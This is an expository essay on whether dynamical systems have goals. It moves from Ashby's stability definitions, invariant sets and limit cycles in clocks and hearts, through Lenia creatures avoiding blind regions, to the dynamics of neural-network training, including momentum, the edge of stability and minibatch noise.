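Ashby defines a trajectory as stable if it never leaves a region the observer has specified beforehand. Any motion inside that region counts as stable, including oscillation. He points out that many thermostats settle into a steady oscillation, and says he has little interest in the details of what happens at the exact centre.

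A few pages later, however, he writes that every stable system returns to its resting state after a displacement. That doesn't follow from his definition, because a frictionless pendulum with a small swing also stays within a region but never comes back to rest. The homeostat happened to both stay within a region and return to a resting state.

### Checking the edge of the region

The invariant-set criterion requires only that a state stay in a region once it is inside, and it treats that region as the goal. Whether a region is invariant can be checked at its edge alone, because a state that changes continuously cannot leave without crossing it. At every point on the edge, the motion must point inwards or along the edge. If the edge is smooth, this condition is F · n ≤ 0, where F is the velocity of the state at a point on the edge and n is an arrow pointing straight out of the region there.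 Mitio Nagumo proved a general version of this test in 1942.

Suppose that x is the deviation of some quantity from its set value, y is the rate at which x changes, and the system obeys x' = y, y' = −x, as a frictionless pendulum does for small swings. Let the region be the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. At a point (x, y) on its edge, the outward normal n is (x, y) and the velocity F is (y, −x), so F · n = xy − yx = 0. The motion there runs along the edge, so the disc is invariant. A system that starts at (0.5, 0) follows x = 0.5 cos t, y = −0.5 sin t, going round a circle of radius 0.5 every 6.28 units of time without ever settling. It has no goal by the attractor criterion, but by the invariant-set criterion its goal is to stay in the disc.

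Ashby's limits apply to each variable separately, so if x and y must each stay between −1 and 1, the region is a square rather than a disc. This square is not invariant. At the point (1, 0.5) on its right-hand side, x' is 0.5, so x is still rising and the state leaves. The largest invariant set inside the square is the disc. A region defined by acceptable values therefore need not be invariant, and to get an invariant set one has to remove the states that are acceptable now but lead out of the limits later.

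The example also shows that a system can satisfy the criterion while undisturbed without doing anything to restore its supposed goal after a disturbance. Like any frictionless pendulum, this system does nothing to undo a push, so a state pushed out of the disc stays out. The homeostat also satisfies the criterion while undisturbed, but when a magnet goes past 45°, it starts a search that usually brings the magnet back.

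### Too many regions

The whole state space is always invariant, so every process meets the criterion. Requiring an attractor to be smaller than its basin excludes the trivial case for attractors, but a similar requirement barely helps here, because smaller invariant sets are so common. The states a system passes through from any starting state onward form an invariant set. Under x' = 1, a body drifting to the right never leaves the region to the right of its present position, but few people would say that its goal is to stay there. For the frictionless pendulum, every range of energies defines an invariant set, so the pendulum would have infinitely many goals, and its dynamics give no reason to prefer one to another.

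Something other than the dynamics therefore has to pick out the region. Ashby says that naming the species fixes the essential variables and their limits. He also proposes finding these variables by experiment, starting members of the species from many different states and observing which large changes fade and which grow until the animal becomes "something very different from what it was originally". But someone has to judge what counts as very different. Ashby remarks that a live horse is obviously distinct from a dead one because they fetch quite different prices, and prices depend on what buyers want.

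Judged by the dynamics alone, the states of a dead horse are a better candidate for a goal region than those of a living one. A dead horse's pulse stays at zero and its temperature stays near that of its surroundings, while the states in which a horse is alive are not strictly invariant, because every horse eventually dies. Ashby allows for this when he says that an animal that always kept its essential variables within limits could die only of old age. If a criterion required a system to stay in its region forever, survival would not count as any animal's goal. Requiring only a long stay would leave an observer to decide how long is long enough.

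Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says the machine comes to rest only when it has found behaviour that keeps a critical variable within "desirable limits", and that the essential values may be interpreted as a goal. Ashby was the one who found those limits desirable. Bedau would choose the goal region by its value to some beneficiary.

One could instead look for the region in the machine's construction. The homeostat has a relay that closes at about 45°, so an engineer who had never heard of Ashby could find the limit by taking the machine apart. A pendulum has no such part, but a heap of dry sand has a similar limit without having a goal. When its slope becomes steeper than about 34°, grains slide until it is less steep. A limit that triggers a rearrangement is therefore useful evidence about which region matters in a system, but the sand suggests that it is not sufficient for a goal.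 The same doubt applies to narrower sets that the dynamics do determine, such as chain components, the largest sets of states that can all be reached from one another when arbitrarily small errors are allowed.

### The claim that everything goes to equilibrium

Ashby came to believe that a system's own dynamics do most of the selecting. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces his argument from *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962). Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system going to equilibrium therefore passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one, which is selection in the sense that the system leaves some states and keeps others. Ashby concludes that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments.

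The argument depends on a rule that merges states. Suppose a machine has four states, a, b, c and d. If a, b and c all lead to b, and d leads to c, then the machine is in b after at most two steps, and it has selected b in Ashby's sense. If instead a leads to b, b to c, c to d and d back to a, the rule is just as determinate, but the machine cycles through all four states forever and rejects none.

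Continuous systems can behave like the second machine too. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the claim, from the second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960), that all isolated systems whose present state determines what they do next go towards equilibrium from any start. Shalizi calls this an overstatement, because chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which obey the laws of mechanics without friction, can wander over essentially all of their states. For example, an idealised billiard ball can bounce forever around a table with a round obstacle in the middle. From almost every start, it comes as close as one likes to every combination of position and direction. Its speed never changes, so "essentially all" here means all the states with the energy it started with.

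Shalizi still thinks Ashby's theory has merit, and suggests restating it with "attractor" in place of "equilibrium". The restated theory would cover systems that settle into a cycle, but not the billiard ball, whose only attractor is the trivial one. One could also broaden "equilibrium" to include any region a system never leaves, in line with Ashby's definition of stability. The claim would then be true of every system, but only because no system leaves its whole state space. Ashby's own machine is poor evidence for a law about isolated systems, since it runs on a power supply and relies on the viscosity of water to slow its magnets.

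### Transient attractors

Barandiaran and Rama keep the idea that goals are attractors but deny that a system's goal must be where it ends up. They argue that if every end state were a goal, no system could ever fail, and a living agent's primary goal would be to die. Their premise that every end state is an attractor is slightly too strong, since a pendulum can come to rest balanced upright, and that state is not an attractor. Their objection still holds, because death is an attractor. They add that people satisfy their goals and move on, whereas a system that reaches an ordinary attractor stays there.

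They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, which changes shape under the ball as it moves. When an agent reaches a goal, a new low point forms elsewhere. They do not attempt a precise mathematical account, but a simple model shows what one might look like. Let an animal's position x obey x' = g − x, where g is the place that currently attracts it. At first g is 1, where there is water. When the animal comes within 0.1 of the water, g changes to −1, the position of its nest, and when it comes within 0.1 of the nest, g changes back. The animal then travels back and forth between −0.9 and 0.9, taking about 2.9 units of time each way.

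While g is 1, the water attracts the animal from every position. But if the state includes g as well as x, neither the water nor the nest is an attractor, because the animal stays at neither. An attractor can be transient only if the state omits whatever causes the rule to change. Ashby similarly observes that someone watching only the homeostat's magnets sees one pattern of motion replace another, but that a single, unchanging rule governs the magnets and switch positions together. The homeostat replaces its arrangement only after a failure, whereas an organism also drops a goal after achieving it.

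Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as nested. In one example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop, and finds the drink in a café. Each search is a means to getting the drink, which serves further goals, such as comfort and company. The highest goal is to maintain the agent's own organised pattern of behaviour.

Nesting makes error possible. Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a well-known experiment on infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. The attractor criterion would make A the goal of that movement because the movement ends there. Barandiaran and Rama describe two competing attractors, one that repeated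 reaching has built up at A and one that depends on a short-term memory of B. They count the reach as an error because it does not get the infant the toy. Psychologists have told them that some infants then search at B, which would support this reading, but Barandiaran and Rama found few published records of what infants do immediately after the mistake.

Self-maintenance also means staying within a region, so this account offers a way to choose the region. The organism's own organisation determines it, because the organism's parts and habits depend on one another to continue. The homeostat would not qualify, since Ashby chose its limits and its parts do not depend on the magnets staying within those limits. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts may be directed towards goals that a designer or user assigns, but deny that artefacts have purposes of their own.

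Goals that lead to an agent's death are harder to explain as self-maintenance. Ashby sets aside behaviour that serves the survival of the race. Barandiaran and Rama can explain some of these cases because, in their view, the identity an agent maintains is more than its body, so a hunger striker may preserve that identity by refusing food. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is harder for them to explain, because spawning leads to the end of both its body and its pattern of behaviour.

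## Clocks and moving patterns: cycles that restore themselves

Rosenblueth and colleagues give the clock as one counterexample to the view that all machines are purposeful. They accept that people design clocks for a purpose and that a clock's performance is orderly. But they deny that the performance is purposeful, because there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives".

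This argument assumes that a process without an end point has nothing to aim at. By 1943 mathematicians already knew that a process could approach a repeating cycle instead. In 1929 the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Andronov had identified self-sustained oscillations with isolated closed curves that neighbouring trajectories approach in spirals. Mathematicians call such a curve a limit cycle, and "isolated" means that no other closed orbit lies right beside it. According to *Poincare's forgotten conferences on wireless telegraphy* (2014), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had linked self-sustained oscillations to limit cycles about twenty years before Andronov, who had probably not read him.

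### A circle that attracts

Lahiri and Gupta (2026), in *Quantum synchronization*, illustrate limit cycles with a point that moves in a plane. Its distance r from the centre and its angle θ follow the equations r' = r(1 − r²) and θ' = 1. The angle grows steadily, so the point goes round the centre once every 6.28 units of time. The distance grows if it is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. A point that starts at distance 0.5 is at 0.84 after one unit of time and at 0.97 after two. A point that starts at distance 2 is at 1.05 after one unit and at 1.01 after two.

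The circle r = 1 is an attractor because it is closed and invariant, and every trajectory converges to it except the one that stays at the centre. No smaller part of the circle is an attractor, because a trajectory on the circle passes through all of it.

The function V = (r² − 1)² is zero on the circle and positive elsewhere. By the chain rule, V' = 4r(r² − 1) · r' = −4r²(r² − 1)². V' is negative everywhere except on the circle and at the centre, so V is a strict Lyapunov function on the basin, which is the plane without its centre. The process meets both the attractor and the Lyapunov criteria, although the state never stops moving.

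Repetition ruled out a strict Lyapunov function for the frictionless pendulum, but not for this system. The only moving trajectory that repeats exactly is the circle itself, and V does not have to fall there because the circle is the target set. A limit cycle can therefore be the attractor of a process with a Lyapunov function, but never of steepest descent on a potential. Steepest descent would lower the potential all the way round the cycle, so the point would return to its start with a lower value than before, which is impossible.

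An observer can't recognise a limit cycle from undisturbed motion alone. Lahiri and Gupta compare two predator–prey models. In the older Lotka–Volterra model, both populations rise and fall in a closed orbit, but another closed orbit lies beside it, so a harsh winter would permanently move the populations to a different cycle. The more realistic Rosenzweig–MacArthur model can have a true limit cycle, to which the populations would return after such a disturbance.

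### Clocks and hearts

A pendulum clock works like the point in the plane. In *The thermodynamics of clocks*, Milburn (2020) analyses the escapement, the toothed wheel and anchor through which a falling weight pushes the pendulum during each swing. Averaged over a full swing, the size of the swing, r, obeys r' = −Γr/2 + c, where Γ is the strength of the friction and c depends on the strength and timing of the pushes. Friction shrinks a wide swing more than a narrow one, while the pushes add the same amount to both, so the two effects balance at r* = 2c/Γ.

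The equation is equivalent to r' = −(Γ/2)(r − r*), so the gap between the present swing and r* shrinks by the same law as the temperature gap between the coffee and the room, but at a different rate. With the friction Milburn uses in an example, Γ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by about 27% in each full swing.

Ordinary clocks can be slower to recover. Oliveira and Melo (2014), in *Huygens synchronization of two pendulum clocks*, filmed the pendulum of a weight-driven clock running down without pushes and found that it lost about 1% of its normal top speed per swing. They use a model of Andronov's in which the speeds after two successive pushes are related by vₙ₊₁ = √((vₙ − a)² + h²), where a is the speed lost to friction in a full swing and h²/2 is the energy the escapement supplies. The steady speed is a/2 + h²/(2a). Small deviations from it shrink by about 1% per swing, so this clock takes about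 a minute and a half to halve them. The basin has an edge in this model, because a pendulum that starts with less speed than it loses in one swing never reaches the next push. A stopped clock therefore does not run again until someone sets it going.

Lahiri and Gupta also list the heartbeat among limit cycles. The heart is a better test of the 1943 argument than the clock, because hardly anyone doubts that a heartbeat serves an end, and a heart that stops has failed. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) makes the same argument about whole organisms, whose only true equilibrium is death. But an equilibrium point is only the simplest kind of attractor, and in other kinds the system can keep moving.

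Butterfield requires an individual to stay forever in its goal state. Whether a cycle can meet this condition depends on how finely one describes the system. If the goal state is a single point on the cycle, the clock and the heart both fail immediately because they move past it. Both can pass if one state includes all the points of the cycle, which Butterfield's grouping of microscopic states would allow.

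### From an attractor to a Lyapunov function

The function V above was a lucky guess, but converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that such a function exists when a system is stable. They reverse Lyapunov's own method, which starts from a function and concludes that the system is stable. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces how mathematicians first proved these theorems for fixed points and then extended them to larger sets, including limit cycles.

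*Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) states a version of the theorem that covers limit cycles. It applies to a compact set (in a plane, one that is closed and bounded) if trajectories inside the set have always been there and never leave. The set must also be asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Such a set has a smooth Lyapunov function, defined on its entire basin, that is zero on the set and decreases along trajectories everywhere else in the basin.

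Massera's proof for fixed points shows where such a function comes from. From a given start, add up how far the system will be from its target at every future moment, using a measure of distance that keeps the total finite. As time passes, the earlier part of the sum drops out, so the sum that remains gets smaller. For the coffee equation x' = −x, adding up the squared distance gives ∫₀^∞ x²e^(−2t) dt = x²/2, which is exactly the Lyapunov function in the coffee example. For the circle, adding up (r² − 1)² gives

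U = (r² − 1 − ln r²)/2,

which falls at the rate (r² − 1)². Unlike V, it grows without limit as the starting point approaches the centre, because a point that starts there takes longer and longer to get away.

This construction requires knowing the solutions in advance, so it is little help to an engineer looking for a Lyapunov function. For the philosophical question, it is enough that such a function exists. Whenever a process has a compact, asymptotically stable set smaller than its basin, it meets the Lyapunov criterion on that basin, whether the set is a point, a cycle or something more complicated.

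The requirement that nearby trajectories stay near is essential. A dial hand that obeys θ' = 1 − cos θ moves forward at every angle except 0, where it stops. Every trajectory ends up at 0, so 0 is an attractor in the sense used here. But a hand nudged slightly past 0 goes all the way round before it stops again. No continuous function can be strict with 0 as its target set, because its value just past 0 would have to be almost the same as at 0, then fall throughout the trip round and still finish at the value for 0. So 0 counts as the hand's goal under the attractor criterion but not under the Lyapunov criterion.

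Kvalheim and Koditschek also use a theorem that limits the basin of a cycle. A compact, asymptotically stable set and its basin have the same holes, in a precise topological sense. A circle has a hole and the plane has none, so the basin of a limit cycle in the plane cannot be the whole plane. In the example, the basin leaves out only the centre. If the state also has a height z that obeys z' = −z, the basin leaves out the entire vertical axis. A fixed point can attract every state in the plane or in three-dimensional space, but the basin of a limit cycle always leaves out some states.

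### What a push changes for good

Convergence to a cycle does not determine where on the cycle the system will be. *Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (Gebrezabher, 2025) describes this position by the asymptotic phase. Two states have the same asymptotic phase if the trajectories from them eventually move together. For the rule r' = r(1 − r²), θ' = 1, the asymptotic phase is the angle θ. If a push moves the point outwards and forwards by 0.5 radians, r returns to 1, but the point stays 0.5 radians ahead of where it would have been.

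A push can shift the phase even if it doesn't immediately change the angle. Gebrezabher's second example has the same circle as its attractor, but the angle changes at the rate θ' = r², so the point turns faster when it is farther out. If a push moves the point straight outwards from distance 1 to distance 2, the point gains ln 2, or about 0.69 radians (11% of a full turn), over an unpushed point as it drifts back.

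Lahiri and Gupta call the phase neutrally stable, because a disturbance to it neither grows nor fades. *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* (2024), a tutorial on the biological clock that times segment formation in vertebrate embryos, concludes that weak disturbances of an oscillator change only its phase.

Small random disturbances make a clock's phase drift. In Milburn's model, the size of the swing stays close to r* however long the disturbances continue, while the typical phase error grows with the square root of time. A wider swing slows the drift but loses more energy to friction, so a more accurate clock has to give off more heat. For an ordinary pendulum clock at room temperature, this source of error is tiny compared with knocks and temperature changes.

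A clock is supposed to show the right time, but its dynamics do not restore the right time after a disturbance. If someone stops the pendulum for ten minutes and starts it again, the swing soon returns to normal, but the clock stays ten minutes slow until somebody moves the hands. The clock is persistent and plastic with respect to its swing, but not with respect to the time. Rosenblueth and colleagues were right that an isolated clock is not directed toward the right time, but they were wrong if they meant that its movement does not return to any pattern.

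An outside rhythm can make the phase recover too. The phase difference φ between an oscillator and a weak periodic signal approximately follows φ' = Δω − ε sin φ, where Δω is the difference between the oscillator's natural frequency and the signal's frequency, and ε is the strength of the signal. When ε is larger than |Δω|, φ has a stable fixed point at which the oscillator keeps in step with the signal, and φ returns there after a disturbance.

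Oliveira and Melo observed something similar in two pendulum clocks fixed to an aluminium rail on a wall. Each clock's tick sent a small shock along the rail to the other. Over recordings of more than three days, the clocks repeatedly settled about half a cycle apart, with one pendulum swinging left as the other swung right. A closing door or a stopping lift could disturb them, but the faster clock then ran ahead until they were about half a cycle apart again.

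This fits the 1943 definition of a final condition surprisingly well, because one object has reached a definite relation in time to another. But few people would say that either clock is trying to oppose the other. Once the phase has a resting point, the coupled clocks raise the same difficulty as the marble in a bowl.

### What the goal of a cycle would be

The limit cycle is almost the goal of the heart or the clock, but a set of states leaves out the motion. If the rule is changed to r' = r(1 − r²), θ' = 0, the point moves straight in or out until it reaches the circle, and stops there. The circle is still the smallest attractor, and V still falls at the same rate at every point, since V' does not depend on θ'. Both criteria therefore assign this process the same goal as the original one, even though, if the original were a beating heart, this one would be a heart that had stopped partway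 through a beat.

The obvious repair is to define the goal as the attractor together with the motion on it. This works for the heart, because the goal then includes the rate of beating, which matters to the body, and excludes the phase, which mostly does not. A heart that resumes its rhythm a third of a second late has lost very little. The repair fails for a clock, because its owner needs the phase to be right in order to tell the time. Neither system restores its phase after a disturbance, so the difference lies in what the rhythm is for, as Bedau would expect.

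### Patterns that turn away from blind regions

Some systems benefit from leaving part of their state free. Cool and colleagues found examples in Lenia, a simulated world that Bert Chan introduced in 2019. Lenia is a grid whose opposite edges join, and each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. All cells follow the same rule. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average of the numbers around it, and a fixed growth function turns that average into a small increase or decrease in the cell's own number, which stays between 0 and 1. Under some rules, some starting arrangements form compact blobs that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Researchers call these blobs creatures.

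Cool and colleagues tested what happens when a creature meets a region that gives it no information. They marked some cells as invisible, and any cell with invisible neighbors averaged only its visible ones, with the weights scaled up to compensate. The cells received no signal that a region was dangerous, and nobody had designed or evolved the creatures to deal with such regions.

The experiment tested four creatures in ten environments, each with a different arrangement of blind regions. Each creature started in the centre of each environment, once facing in each of 360 directions, for a total of 14,400 runs of 2,000 steps each. The main measure was how much of each run the creature survived.

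Three of the four creatures tend to turn away from the blind regions. The Orbium does this best. It travels straight until the surroundings of its active cells begin to overlap a blind region. If the region is on its front right, it turns left, more sharply as it gets closer. It copes better when it approaches at an angle than head-on. The second creature often follows the edge of a region and then leaves in a new direction. When it meets a region head-on, it sometimes collapses into a pulsating shape and comes out travelling the opposite way. The third mostly skirts the edges, and the fourth dies when it runs into a blind region.

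In a second experiment, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent blind patch of three by three cells over each active cell of each creature in turn, and recorded how long the creature took to recover its shape, how distorted it became and how far its heading changed. A patch on one side generally made the creature turn toward the other. The direction of the turn therefore depends on where the disturbance is, which counts against the idea that the surviving runs are simply those in which a creature happened to turn the right way.

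Large turns occurred only when recovery was slow and the creature became badly distorted. Many slow, distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn, so distortion seems necessary but not sufficient for a large turn. The patches that caused the largest turns lay next to those that killed the creature or changed it into something else. The fourth creature has lethal spots along most of its front, which leaves few places where a disturbance could turn it without killing it.

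Cool and colleagues explain these results by the shape of the basin of attraction. A mild disturbance leaves the creature deep inside the basin, and it returns quickly with almost the same heading. A stronger one pushes it close to the edge, and it recovers slowly and may come back facing another way. A still stronger one pushes it out of the basin. This explanation fits the data well, but it is an inference, because nobody has mapped the edge. There are far too many possible grid states to search, and they describe finding the edge directly as an open problem.

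There are two further reasons for caution. A blind patch changes the rule near it as well as the state, so the basin under the ordinary rule predicts only what happens after the creature has left the patch. The test for recovery is also rough. It sorts the values of the active cells from highest to lowest and compares the list with a typical list for that creature, so the same values scattered across the grid would pass. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different arrangements can give identical results on this measure, but report that it reliably separates intact creatures from dead, exploded and transformed ones.

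### Recovering the shape but not the heading

A creature that has moved ten cells to the left or turned by 90 degrees is still the same creature, because Lenia's rule works the same way in every place and direction, apart from small effects of the square grid. The creature's attractor is therefore a family of states with the same shape in every position and heading. Cool and colleagues call position and heading "free variables", meaning that they can change without the state leaving the attractor.

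A clock's phase is free in the same sense. After a disturbance, the clock recovers the size of its swing but not its phase, and the Orbium recovers its shape but not its heading. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality because only some features of the end state are the same regardless of the starting state.

The clock gains nothing from its shifted phase, but the Orbium's shifted heading keeps it from travelling straight back into the blind region, as a creature that always recovered its old heading would. Cool and colleagues identify two requirements for this: there must be a free variable, and disturbances must be able to change it. The fourth creature barely meets the second requirement. Its heading is as free as the Orbium's, but disturbances seldom change it much without destroying the creature.

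Ashby's homeostat searched blindly for a setting that worked, whereas the Orbium turns in a suitable direction from the start. This makes the Orbium look more purposeful, but it adapts less because it cannot try another response when its fixed one fails.

Under the attractor criterion, avoiding blind regions is not one of the Orbium's goals. The attractor includes every heading, so a creature that turned towards a blind region and somehow survived would also have reached its goal. At most, the creature's goal under this criterion is to keep its shape, and turning away is a means to it. Cool and colleagues interpret the behaviour similarly, suggesting that keeping its shape is "perhaps" a creature's goal.

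### Energy and the geometry of the basin

Cool and colleagues object to Heylighen's energy condition on the basis of cases like the Orbium, which meets many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness in a world without energy. The electricity that runs the simulation does not answer this objection, because the computer also uses electricity to update an empty grid. The total of the cell values is a better candidate for something like energy, since a creature dies when the total falls almost to zero. But the growth function creates and destroys this quantity freely, and there is no supply that a creature could use up.

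The pendulum clock strengthens the objection. Its limit cycle lasts only while the falling weight supplies energy, and Milburn stresses that every clock is a system out of equilibrium. Under Heylighen's condition, the clock therefore has a goal and the Orbium does not, although the Orbium handles its disturbances more flexibly. Someone who thinks no simulated pattern can have a goal will accept this result for the Orbium, but would still have to explain why the clock qualifies.

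Cool and colleagues favour a single scale, for which they suggest measuring how many dimensions the attractor has, how strongly disturbances change the free variables, and what the basin is like near its edge. They say it remains open whether the geometry of the basin is enough.

Their own results give a reason to doubt it. They point out that nothing guarantees a creature will turn away from a blind region rather than towards it. A creature that turned towards such regions just as sharply could match the Orbium on all three properties: the number of dimensions of its attractor, how easily its heading changes and how intricate the edge of its basin is. It would still keep steering itself into the regions that can kill it.

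## Training a network on a fixed loss

We cannot use the geometry of a Lenia creature's basin to judge whether the creature is doing well or badly. In machine learning, engineers avoid this difficulty by defining a measure of success before training starts. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The loss L is a number that measures how large the network's errors are on a set of training examples, and training changes the weights to lower it. If the examples and the scoring method stay the same, L is a fixed function on the state space of all possible weights.

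Gradient flow is the simplest idealised version of training. The weights w move straight down the slope of the loss L according to w' = −∇L, where the gradient ∇L lists the slope in each direction. By the chain rule, dL/dt = ∇L · w' = −|∇L|², so the loss falls wherever the gradient is not zero. The loss is a potential for this process and therefore also a Lyapunov function. For L = x²/2, the rule is x' = −x, the same equation as for the cooling coffee. By the Lyapunov criterion, the goal is a low loss, as an engineer would also say.

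Training can end at a high loss, because the loss stops falling wherever its gradient is zero, including at a poor local minimum. Some losses also have no minimum. For example, a common loss for classifying a single example with one weight is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its gradient flow is w' = 1/(1 + e^w), so the weight grows forever and the loss keeps falling toward 0 without reaching it. No bounded set of weights is therefore an attractor, even though the loss always falls.

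### Momentum

Engineers often speed up training by adding momentum, so that each step carries over part of the previous one. With small steps, the weights then move like a ball slowed by friction. For the loss L = x²/2 and light friction, the weight x follows x'' + 0.2x' + x = 0, which also describes small swings of a damped pendulum.

Suppose the weight starts at rest at x = 1. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0 in about 1.7 units of time. The weight is still moving at that point, so it overshoots to x = −0.73 and the loss climbs back to about 0.27. The loss is therefore not a Lyapunov function for this process, but the sum of the loss and the kinetic energy, x²/2 + (x')²/2, is, like the energy of the damped pendulum. This sum falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.36 when the loss reaches 0, and to 0.27 when the weight turns back. LaSalle's principle again shows that the process ends at rest at the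 minimum.

With momentum, the attractor is the same, but the state now includes a velocity, and the loss the engineer chose is only one of the two terms in the Lyapunov function.

### Large steps

Because a computer cannot follow a continuous flow, it uses gradient descent, which moves the weights from w to w − η∇L(w) at each step, where η is the step size. For L = Sx²/2, where S is the curvature, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With S = 1, a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9. A step size of 1.5 multiplies it by −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum but still gets closer. A step size of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, and the jumps grow without limit. The threshold between convergence and divergence is S = 2/η.

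The sharpness of a network's loss at a given point is its largest curvature in any direction. Older theory guaranteed that the loss would fall as long as the sharpness stayed below 2/η, which suggested that successful training would stay in that region.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness of the loss usually does not stay below the threshold for stable training. In one run they trained a small network on 5,000 images, using all of them at every step, with a step size of 0.01 and hence a threshold of 200. After the sharpness rose to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth more and more widely along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss rose sharply. The run did not diverge, however. The sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold, and the loss kept falling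 over long periods despite short-term rises.

The same thing happened with other networks and tasks, and with momentum, which moves the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new, higher threshold. Training with steps small enough to avoid the edge is possible but slow, and in one comparison it took 3,700 steps instead of the 1,000 needed with larger ones.

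Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an exact condition for one step to lower the loss. If d is the step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by −(|d|²/2)(2/η − r). It falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above. Adding up all the steps of a run gives

Σ|d|²(2/η − r) = 2 × (the total fall in the loss).

The loss cannot go below its lowest value, so its total fall is limited. If the sum of the squared steps grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, the average of r, weighted by |d|², must therefore approach 2/η. This explains why the curvature has to hover near 2/η if the weights keep moving, but not why they keep moving. The argument doesn't apply to gradient descent on x²/2 with a step size of 0.1, for example, which takes ever smaller steps and stops with a curvature of 1, far below its threshold of 20.

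A feedback loop prevents the swings from growing without limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes it with a more detailed approximation of the loss than the older theory's. At a distance x from the average position along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, (x²/2)∇S, where S is now the sharpness. The term is the same on both sides of the valley, so it does not cancel out as the weights jump across. Each step therefore moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness, and larger swings move them faster. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink, and then the sharpness starts to rise again.

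This is negative feedback much as the cyberneticians described it, with a target value of 2/η. No engineer intended that target, which is a by-product of the step size η. If every quantity that a process regulates were one of its goals, training would have a goal that its designers found only through measurement.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) analyses the loop in a model with two weights. If a is the size of the swings and y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, both suitably scaled, then a' = ηay and y' = η(1 − a²/2). For positive a, the quantity y²/2 + a²/4 − ln a stays constant, so a and y follow a closed orbit, like the angle and speed of a frictionless pendulum.

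Over a longer period this conserved quantity drifts. In the model, whether it drifts up or down depends on the finer shape of the valley. In real networks it seems to drift down as long as only one direction has reached the edge, for reasons Berthier leaves open. When a second direction reaches the edge, the fluctuations grow and persist, because in general no constant swing size can hold both curvatures in place. Berthier's derivation matches terms of the same size but does not prove that the leftover terms stay small.

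Cohen and colleagues derive a smooth path, the central flow, for the weights averaged over the swings. The sharpness never exceeds 2/η along this path, and they prove that the loss never rises. Their derivation of the path is informal, but in tests on a range of networks it followed the averaged weights closely, though less closely with very large steps. The loss is therefore a Lyapunov function for the central flow, which approximates training. The actual weights have a higher loss than their average because they are on the walls of a valley and the average is near its floor.

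The newest account, from November 2026, uses a function of two successive positions that Litman introduced. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write it in terms of the midpoint m of the two positions and half the difference between them, δ:

Ψ = ½[L(m + δ) + L(m − δ)] − |δ|²/η.

When δ is 0, Ψ is the loss. The level points of Ψ correspond to the points where gradient descent stops and the pairs of points between which it can jump forever. Regis and Chewi approximate training by a smooth motion that takes m downhill on Ψ and δ uphill. For L = Sx²/2, Ψ = Sm²/2 + (S/2 − 1/η)δ². Moving uphill then shrinks δ if S is below 2/η and enlarges it if S is above, which is how the jumps behave. The method also covers momentum and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and its equations followed the training of several networks through the transition to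 the edge. Averaging the motion again, over the slower cycle that Berthier studied, gives the central flow.

Ψ generates the motion but is not a Lyapunov function, because changes in m lower it and changes in δ raise it. So at the edge of stability, the process does not minimise the function that best explains its steps.

A loss with one weight shows that an attractor can lie away from the minimum. The function L = ln cosh x has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0, where the curvature is 1. With that curvature, a step size of 3 is too large for gradient descent to settle at the minimum. From almost every start, it ends up alternating between about 1.29 and −1.29, with a loss of 0.67 at both points. A run that starts at 0.1 has a loss of only 0.005, but its loss rises as it approaches this cycle. The pair of points is an attractor, and a converse theorem for processes that run in steps gives it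 a strict Lyapunov function. By both criteria the goal is this pair of points, although whoever chose the loss wanted x = 0, which is exactly the average of the two.

### Minibatch noise

In practice, engineers usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. The estimate is right on average, but its errors keep the weights jittering, so they do not come to rest. If we start many runs and wait long enough, though, the fraction of runs with weights in each region may stop changing, which means the weights have reached a steady distribution.

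Runs can keep circulating after their distribution has become steady. If we add the same noise, equally strong in all directions, to the straight descent x' = −x, y' = −y and to the spiral x' = −x − y, y' = x − y, both processes settle into the same bell-shaped distribution around the origin. In the straight descent, as many runs cross any line in one direction as in the other, but in the spiral, more runs go round the origin counterclockwise than clockwise. This net flow is a probability current, like water circulating in a basin while the level at every point stays the same.

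Steepest descent has no rotating part of its own, but uneven noise can give it one. Take the loss L = x² + xy + y² and noise whose variance per unit of time is 4 in the x direction and 2 in the y direction. The steady distribution is proportional to e^(−Φ), where

Φ = (6x² + 8xy + 10y²)/11.

The loss is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But Φ is 6/11 at the first point and 10/11 at the second, so the weights spend about 1.4 times as long near the first. A clockwise current also flows around the minimum, completing a circuit about every 21 units of time.

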